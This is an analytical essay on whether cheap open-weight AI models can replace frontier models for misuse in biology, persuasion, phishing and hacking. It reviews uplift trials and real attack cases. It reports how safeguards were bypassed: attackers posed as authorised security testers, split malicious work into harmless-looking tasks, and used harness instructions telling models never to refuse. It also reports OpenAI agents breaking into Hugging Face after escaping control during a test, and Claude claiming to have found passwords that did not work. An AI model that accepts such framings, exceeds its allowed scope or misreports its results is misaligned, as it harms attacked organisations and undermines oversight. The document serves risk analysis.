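Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works better when it removes a whole field than when it targets a niche topic or a habit such as toxic language. Removing a whole field also harms lawful users, because a model trained without a branch of virology can't help the people who make vaccines. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Developers also can't be sure that a filter has worked until they have paid for the training run. A larger model may need stricter filtering because it learns more from fewer examples, and a model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

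If a document is filtered out of a model's training data, the model could presumably still find it online if it is public, or work from a copy the user supplies. Web search was one of the main reasons the retrained gpt-oss improved in biology. Filtering should therefore help most with knowledge that is hard to find, or that a model can't make sense of without a background in the subject.

Filtering protects the public only if every developer of a comparable open model does it, because attackers will choose an unfiltered one. Even if OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss perfectly, attackers in August 2025 could have downloaded Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1, which did nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

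## Trials with human participants

A model's score on a biology test doesn't show what a person can do with its help. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. But nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work, which requires asking useful questions, noticing wrong answers and carrying out the right ones by hand. On the same test, experts averaged 22%, novices with language models scored 28%, and the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices had older models, which probably explains some of the gap between their score and the latest models' scores, but they may also have failed to get the best answers from the models they had.

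In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with access to the model and the other with only ordinary tools such as web search. They then compare how many people in each group succeed. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly, so a large difference probably comes from the model. To test whether a cheap model can replace a frontier model, researchers add a third group that uses the cheap one. If 10% of people succeed with web search, 30% with the frontier model and 25% with the cheap model, the cheap model provides three-quarters of the frontier model's uplift (15 percentage points versus 20).

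### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Their five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

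Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they finished that task about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with models having no effect or making success less likely.

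The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left the trial with about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a difference between a cheap model and a frontier one would be harder still. If 10% of novices finished with the frontier model and 7% with the cheap one, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That probably helps explain why nobody seems to have run such a trial in a laboratory.

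People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show how to hold and move things. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

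### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA at a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and method, and 12 of them succeeded.

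That is a success rate of 41% for people who started with correct instructions. Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. If a better model had given them all correct instructions and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the computer work right may also have been better at the rest. It also covers only one task.

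Rodriguez and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, which developed the virology test, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial partly supports this argument, because more than half of the novices who had no model learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder.

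However, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. It provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some steps and never required participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and carry out the full process without attracting attention, and a better model would not provide the equipment.

The trial implies that in mid-2025 novices would have lost little by using a cheap model instead of a frontier one. Even if the frontier models had made each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a novice who used a weaker model would have lost only part of that small gain. This may not hold in 2026. If newer frontier models give much better advice, an attacker who can't get one would be at a greater disadvantage, unless open-weight models have improved as much. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 has about the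 same general ability as GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended, so attackers can probably now download a better model than the participants had.

### Planning and analysis on a computer

Models help novices far more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

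On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who had its help, so novices could do better by relying more on the model they have, without needing a stronger one. Models gave no clear uplift on a long virology problem for which everyone received the relevant scientific paper. The group without models scored 58% and the group with them 53%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues think models would have helped with finding the paper, which nobody had to do. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer, but it suggests that someone who already has the right document may not need a model, whether frontier or cheap.

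About 90% of participants with access to models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, so in mid-2025 a novice had little reason to choose an open-weight model to avoid refusals. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions that year, so the advantage of open weights in biology has probably grown.

In smaller trials on planning, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Of the seven developers it lists, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. The other six include DeepSeek and Z.ai,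 which both publish their models' weights.

*RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report, describes a later Anthropic trial in which people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures in their virology plans, compared with 6.6 for people who used the weaker Opus 4.6. The average score was 0.27 without a model and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. If an open-weight model helps about as much as Opus 4.6, switching to it from Mythos Preview would leave about 50% more critical failures in the plan. But a plan with four critical failures is probably as likely to fail as one with six or seven, unless somebody can find and fix them.

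The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A trained person could therefore manage with a cheaper, less accurate model, while novices need the most accurate model they can get because they can't tell good advice from bad.

### Persuasion

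A conversation about politics takes minutes and costs little, so researchers can compare many models on thousands of people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured how much more their agreement rose than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

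Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

The most important test of substitution used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn Llama wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the small and large open models, the method added 2.3 points on average, as much as training with 20 to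 30 times more computing would have. It added only about 0.6 points to closed models, perhaps because their replies varied less, so choosing among them made less difference.

This is the strongest direct evidence in any of these trials that a small open model can replace a frontier one, but it has two weaknesses. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the version Llama matched. The judge was also a version of GPT-4o, retrained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations, which took people more than 8,000 hours at about nine minutes each. An attacker who wanted to avoid relying on OpenAI would need an open model as the judge, and the experiments didn't test whether that works as well. Once somebody has built a good open judge, though, others can copy it for free.

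*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. After the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said in their place, they still trailed the models by about four points.

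The gap in persuasion between the AI and the debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The AI also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted, compared with 12 when restricted. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

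The 2026 study tested only closed models, but any language model writes quickly, so an open-weight one should have most of the same advantage over people. A weaker model's mistakes also matter less in propaganda than in a laboratory, where wrong advice can ruin a week's work. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy itself doesn't help a propagandist, though it doesn't hurt much either.

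The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers from a firm that used to run campaigns for the charity raised 7 pence more than the control group. The fundraisers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. In a conversation as long as those with the debaters, an AI writes about 2,500 tokens, which would cost about a cent at Z.ai's price for GLM-5.3 and 32 cents at Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview. Both models are so much cheaper than a person that the difference between them matters only to someone who wants a very large number of conversations.

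### Phishing

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared messages from AI and from human experts. Both the experts and a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click. AI with human help reached 56%, while 12% of a control group clicked on ordinary messages.

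*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports lower rates from a test inside a large organisation. In one comparison, 684 people received messages written by a language model, and 13% clicked and 5% entered their data. Click rates therefore overstate the damage, since only about two in five of those who clicked gave the attacker anything. The model's messages did significantly better than human ones when they referred to something timely, but the differences on other topics were mostly small.

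These trials compare AI with people, so they don't directly test whether cheap models work as well as expensive ones. Still, if models from 2024 could already match experts, an attacker seems unlikely to need a frontier model from 2026. The best open-weight models now score far above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's general index. A stronger model might still beat the experts, since nearly half the recipients in the 2024 trial didn't click. A direct comparison of cheap and frontier models would be much easier to run than the laboratory one, because about 390 people per group would be enough to tell a 54% click rate from 44%.

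Price favours the cheap model too. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that ordinary phishing was the cheapest kind, but that an attacker with a language model could switch to automated spear phishing for little extra. If a model read 50,000 tokens about each target and wrote 1,000, including drafts, it would cost about 7 cents per target with GLM-5.3 and $1.38 with Mythos Preview. If the expensive model got 54% of people to click and the cheap one half as many, each click would cost about $2.55 with the expensive model and 27 cents with the cheap one. The expensive model would be the better choice only if the attacker had few targets and each was worth a lot.

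### What limits each harm

The trials suggest that a weaker model costs attackers very different amounts in the three kinds of harm.

| | Laboratory biology | Political persuasion | Mass phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit on the harm | Accurate advice, then practical skill and materials | How many people will hold a long conversation, and how often | How many people the messages reach |
| Cost of a model's mistake | Possibly days of work | Very little, since few people notice | One lost victim |
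| Value of extra tries | Low, because checking means doing the work | High, if another model can pick the best reply | High, until the list of targets runs out |
| Loss from using a cheaper model | Potentially large for a novice, smaller for a trained person | Small, after training for persuasion | Probably small |

The entry for biology is the least certain, because nobody has compared models of different strength in a laboratory. If physical skill matters more than Rodriguez and colleagues think, cheap open-weight models will help novices about as little as frontier models do. If accurate advice matters more, frontier models will help novices most until open-weight models catch up.

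Persuasion is limited mainly by attention. Participants were paid and talked with the AI for a median of 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. When they contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that wanted to keep opinions changed would have to keep talking to people, which is when a model's price starts to matter. Generating the text to talk to a million people once a month for a year would cost about $130,000 with GLM-5.3 and $3.8 million with Mythos Preview.

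## Records of real misuse

Unlike volunteers in a trial, who use whichever model the researchers give them, criminals and spies choose their own, and some of their choices have become public.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that it was running security tests for a legitimate firm, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points, and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also hindered the attackers at times by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

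The group could have used a Chinese open-weight model, but chose Claude, an American closed model, even though Anthropic could monitor the group's use and cut off its access. The most likely reason is that Claude was better at long tasks. AISI found that open-weight models of that period lagged six to ten months behind frontier models in hacking. However, Anthropic could see only activity on its own service, so the group may have used open-weight models for other parts of the campaign.

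### A hacker who tried several models

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a hacker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who had set up Claude, an OpenAI model and five Chinese model families but relied on DeepSeek. DeepSeek ran inside Hermes Agent, a free harness that takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The hacker tried to break into more than 460 targets, some with the agent and some by conventional means.

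Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it links to the campaign. There is much less evidence about Claude, because the surviving history contains only ten entries, all of them connection tests and other set-up. Geography may also explain part of the choice of DeepSeek, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. The hacker had to reach both through a third-party relay but could use DeepSeek directly.

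The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own online service, so the weights didn't need to be public. DeepSeek could have read the requests, refused them or closed the account, as OpenAI did, but nothing in Unit 42's report suggests that it did any of this. DeepSeek's permissive service attracted the hacker. The public weights would have mattered only if DeepSeek had become stricter, because the hacker could then have switched to a copy run by another company or a private one.

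The agent's own attacks all failed. In one session in May, it received a single instruction, downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and located 84 installations on the internet. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the exploit. The agent then compared ten kinds of product and switched to n8n, a program for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations it had found in China and identified three running vulnerable versions, but none had the publicly accessible form that the exploit required. The agent had already begun probing targets when it realised that the form had to be publicly accessible.

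A stronger model using the same exploits would have run into the same settings, though it might have noticed the requirement sooner or looked for a new flaw when the known ones failed. Unit 42 says the margin of failure was narrow and that the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 40 systems it probed. But Andy Piazza, Unit 42's research director, told IT Brew in an interview for *unit 42 uncovers ai enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the attackers weren't very successful.

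Some press accounts say that every confirmed success came from manual work, and Unit 42's report supports them. It classes both the theft of data from three organisations and the takeover of 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool, as manual. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that Unit 42 elsewhere counted only three confirmed victims. The true number of victims could be higher, because the hacker deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 saw it.

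The "manual" attacks may still have involved AI help. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks notable, but no chat logs survive. A closed model may therefore have helped with the attacks that worked, while the open-weight model ran the ones that failed.

### Attacks in bulk

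Attackers who used only open-weight models did much better in August and September 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) summarises a second Unit 42 investigation, which covered 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access to or took data from ten of the organisations. The targets included semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups, and Unit 42 believes with moderate confidence that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China.

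The attackers used Cairn, a free harness that has a model review what it has confirmed so far, choose one next action, carry it out and record the result. Many operations began with little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. The attackers used GLM-5.2 for about half of the operations (13), DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. They apparently started with Flash on some targets and brought in the more expensive Pro when Flash failed. This makes financial sense if cheap attempts often work, and it suggests that at least some attackers compare models by results. They didn't use GLM-5.3, although it became available in August.

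Price probably had little to do with their preference for open-weight models. If each operation had used 100 million tokens, all 25 would have cost a little over $600 by AISI's estimates, compared with about $2,100 with Opus 4.6. That difference is trivial to anyone collecting intelligence on the chip industry. They probably cared more about avoiding refusals and account bans, which was easy with these models. Cairn's standard instructions tell the model never to refuse, the attackers added a claim that every job was authorised testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. Attackers had told Claude a similar story a year earlier, so the trick isn't specific to open-weight models, but Anthropic could eventually ban their accounts.

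The attackers reached more than a million member records at an American teachers' union and overwrote a live ballot document at an industry standards body. Yet they got in through familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords, faulty login checks and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that the AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex. One person, or a small team, worked on 19 organisations within two weeks. Somebody also helped the agent by collecting shared passwords for one equipment supplier before it started.

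GLM-5.2's far higher success rate, ten in 19 against "a small number" in thirty, doesn't show that it is better at hacking than Claude was in 2025, because the two groups had different targets and the later group had a more developed harness. It is also unclear why the other nine or more organisations weren't breached, so nobody can tell how many of them a frontier model would have breached.

Other attackers have used Cairn too. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) lists three more investigations:

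- Gambit Security found that a criminal using Cairn and two other free harnesses had broken into at least 27 companies in a campaign against online retailers and stolen more than 600,000 payment card records.
- NorForge found three groups of criminals, the largest of which had run more than 1,100 attack projects. Roughly one task in ten reached its goal, and the successful ones took just under 23 hours on average.
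- Amazon described attacks on universities in East Asia by agents whose operator had supplied only a list of addresses and a goal.

In one of the university attacks, Cairn's agents spent about 16 hours on one server without success, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed. After that, they found a previously unknown flaw in a program for analysing medical images and went from studying the program to writing files on the server in 11 minutes. Cheap repeated attempts are supposed to succeed this way, and they did here partly because nobody stopped the agents during a day of visible failures. A security team that reacted to the password guessing could have shut them out before they reached the flawed program.

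The university case is also an exception to Unit 42's finding that attackers merely exploit old weaknesses more often. But Help Net Security doesn't name the models behind these three campaigns, and Cairn can run on more than one model. The campaigns are good evidence that free harnesses work in real attacks, but they don't directly show whether cheap models can replace frontier ones.

Ding and Anderson also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which says hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The supply of new open-weight models may shrink. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model after the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.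 This may limit what foreigners can download, but is no reason to expect Chinese state-linked groups to lose access.

### Propaganda and abuse imagery

A stronger model can help most with hacking. In two other areas, offenders adopted downloadable models early and seem to have had little reason to look for better ones.

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, reported in September 2025 that the network was writing its articles with self-hosted, uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model from 2024. CopyCop had added at least 200 sites since March 2025. Llama 3 was well behind the frontier by then, but an article on a fake news site only has to look plausible. Because CopyCop ran the model privately, no American company could see the requests or close the account. The use of an older model fits the persuasion experiments,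 in which a small Llama model could match a much larger closed one after special training. A cheap model makes it easy to produce a lot, so the number of sites doesn't prove that CopyCop persuades anyone.

Child sexual abuse imagery may be the clearest case of open-weight models fully replacing frontier models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce as many images as they wanted offline, with no chance of detection. Image generators can run on a home computer, and offenders can judge the results at a glance, so they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

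The closed image services produced better images but had filters against this material, which made them less useful to offenders. Offenders still had to wait for tools that were good enough, first for images and later for video, and the harm rose quickly once they had them. The charity confirmed two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025, probably because usable video generators had become widely available in between. These counts depend on where analysts look and what people report, and they leave out material that offenders make and keep at home.

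### How cases come to light

Every record of misuse is limited because nobody else receives the requests that an attacker sends to a private copy of an open-weight model. Dakota Cary, who studies China for the security company SentinelOne, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that Chinese open-weight models are running "well beyond anyone's oversight". Companies that sell closed models can read what attackers ask for, and several publish what they find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, reports that in late 2025 attackers were working faster with AI when they researched targets, deceived people and wrote malware.

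Suppose 100 gangs use closed models and 100 run private copies of open ones. If companies catch and publicise 20 of the gangs using closed models, and carelessness exposes three of those using open models, the public record will contain nearly seven closed-model cases for every open-model case, even though both are equally common. Nobody can correct for this bias because the real detection rates are unknown.

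Most of the recent hacking cases came to light through an attacker's mistake.

| Case | How investigators learned of it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic monitored its own service | Claude, closed |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | The agent accidentally published the hacker's home folder | Mainly DeepSeek, through its maker's service |
| Card theft from retailers, 2026 | Gambit Security examined the attacker's own server | Not named |
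| Three criminal groups, 2026 | NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels | Not named |
| University attacks, 2026 | Amazon found a control panel with no password | Not named |

The Zhuhai hacker had emptied folders after use and switched off logging, but was caught because the agent answered a Telegram command by opening a file server in the wrong folder. An expert who ran a private copy behind a password would probably not appear in the table. The record therefore overrepresents careless attackers, and it can't show what a competent spy agency does with open-weight models. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and to punish.

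Exposed servers have the advantage of preserving failures, which readers need to judge the success rate. Victims call in investigators after an attack has succeeded, and providers usually publish their most striking cases. On exposed servers, NorForge could see the nine in ten tasks that failed, and Unit 42 could see the hacker's agent fail on Langflow and n8n.

The number of reports can also be a misleading measure of misuse. Within about two months, four security companies described attacks that used Cairn. Some of the increase in reports must reflect real use, but once one company has shown what a Cairn control panel looks like, others can search the internet for more. An attacker who uses a less recognisable harness, or a closed model through a stolen account, is harder to find in this way. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to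 publish, but that alone wouldn't explain the exposed panels.

Closed providers also miss a lot of misuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic revealed in February 2026 that three Chinese AI laboratories had sent Claude millions of queries through around 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The laboratories wanted to train their own models rather than attack anyone, but if that many fake accounts could deceive Anthropic, it has presumably missed some criminals too.

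### Hugging Face's defence

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face after getting out of control during a test. No person had directed them to do harm, so this was not misuse in the usual sense. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Any victim of a human attacker could face the same refusal.

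The refusal isn't surprising, because defenders investigating a break-in have to show a model the intruder's commands and ask what they do, and an intruder would ask very similar questions. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also stop some victims, at a moment when they have no time to apply for an exemption. With a private copy, the victim also doesn't have to send its logs, which may contain passwords, to another company.

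Wei (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, treats the episode as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The episode does show that keeping weights private doesn't stop a developer from losing control of its own agents. It is weaker evidence that publishing weights makes the public safer overall. Within about two months, the Cairn attackers were running the same GLM-5.2 against semiconductor companies and human rights groups, so the model's readiness to help had served both attackers and defenders. Closed developers could also meet much of the defenders' need by approving incident responders in advance, as Anthropic has begun to do with its access tiers for security professionals, though this wouldn't help a small company that has never thought of applying.

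### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before the end of October 2026, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered the first open-weight model to reach the same level. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He did expect a leak to cause more security incidents, but by speeding up existing trends rather than creating a new kind of danger. He wrote that people who warned that open weights would cripple the internet had made a testable prediction and were "set up to be wrong".

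Someone on social media gave the name Black October to the events that followed. Within days, developers and researchers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including ones in GitLab, where programmers store and share code, and a pair known as PHP2Shell in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert gave the Binance case little weight because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being robbed.

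No one has established which models, if any, found the PHP and GitLab flaws, so the connection with open weights is an inference. A public disclosure usually means someone reported the flaw so the developer could fix it, whereas a criminal would want to keep it secret. The wave of disclosures may therefore come more from defenders using closed models. Firms with early access to Mythos Preview were already disclosing dozens more flaws a month than expected. Open-weight models could still do damage during the patch gap after a disclosure, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits suggest.

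His critics have a strong reply to the comparison with GLM-5.3. By August, Anthropic's partners had had months to use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws, whereas a leak in April would have given attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day. The quiet September may show that this head start worked, so it doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless.

Timing is a second problem for Lambert's argument. The Cairn attackers that Unit 42 studied were active in August and September, and the university attacks began on 8 September, but reports of both came out only in November. These campaigns had already taken place when Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence of harm. In September, Fasano and colleagues had judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors. A month without reported disasters doesn't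 contradict that judgment, because it was about what attackers could do.

The critics' arguments also have weaknesses. Lambert reviewed what prominent people said in April and found that some of it was stronger than they now admit. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe", which is easier to defend because it gives no date or scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had predicted that a supply of unknown flaws in nearly all software would cause "chaos". Lambert thinks this was the most reasonable of the three statements, and notes that the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products.

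The published attacks fit Lambert's "acceleration" better than they fit a disaster. In the known attacks with named open-weight models, the attackers exploited old flaws and weak passwords, at a pace that one operator could not have kept up alone. The closest case to what Mowshowitz described is the previously unknown flaw in the medical imaging program, but that is specialist software, and an unnamed model found the flaw. The named models were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, which were far weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so these cases are a poor test of what an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would do.

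On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he wasn't an expert on security. He partly withdrew the word "fine", which he thinks suits readers who already expected a turbulent period but undersells the problem to those who didn't. He also gave more credit to the people who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. He kept his main point about the Firefox experiment, that an attacker with an exploit must still set up a malicious page and attract victims to it. If investigations keep taking about two months to become public, most reports on the Black October attacks won't appear until around the turn of the year.

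## Expert forecasts and decisions to release model weights

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone has had a chance to misuse them, and can't reverse the decision afterwards. A common justification for publishing has three steps:

1. Attackers already have a tool about as good as this model.
2. Publishing the model therefore adds little harm.
3. Publishing it is therefore acceptable.

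The reasoning rests on marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) as the standard for judging open models. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly measured marginal risk. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but they concluded only that the evidence was too weak to settle whether open models were safe. They judged the marginal risk low in a few cases, such as the automated search for software flaws. They also warned that the answer would change as models improved, and their paper came out more than two years before GLM-5.3.

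### The missing baseline

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists in brief. Applied to the Firefox exploits that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, they look like this:

| Step | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
|---|---|
| Say who might attack, and how | A hacker of modest skill turns public repairs into exploits |
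| Estimate the risk without open models | Unknown |
| List the existing defences | Weekly updates and the browser's own protections |
| Show what the open model adds | Working exploits for six versions out of six, at about $1,000 each after costly preparation |
| Judge how hard the added risk is to defend against | Mozilla can publish repairs later and ship them sooner, but can't make people update |
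| State the uncertainties | Whether a novice could set up the harness, attract victims and make money |

Nobody knows how many such exploits attackers were already building, so nobody can say how many GLM-5.3 adds. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. A developer who can't measure the baseline can still compare benchmark scores, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But that only shows that two models do equally well on a test, while the first step of the argument is about what attackers can actually get.

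### When a closed model counts as an existing tool

If the existing tool is a closed model, attackers can use it only until its developer stops them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 tests, skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker whose account the company closed after three tries would have only a 19% chance of success. Someone with downloaded weights has unlimited tries and hardly needs them, because other people have already removed the refusals from many models. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies open-weight safety, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a keyword search on Hugging Face turns up 15,000 such models.

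Casper also thinks that a closed developer who uses every available safeguard can make a model very secure against consistent misuse. However, on 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. The article, whose author interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, also reports that the group had used major closed models in its operations since 2023.

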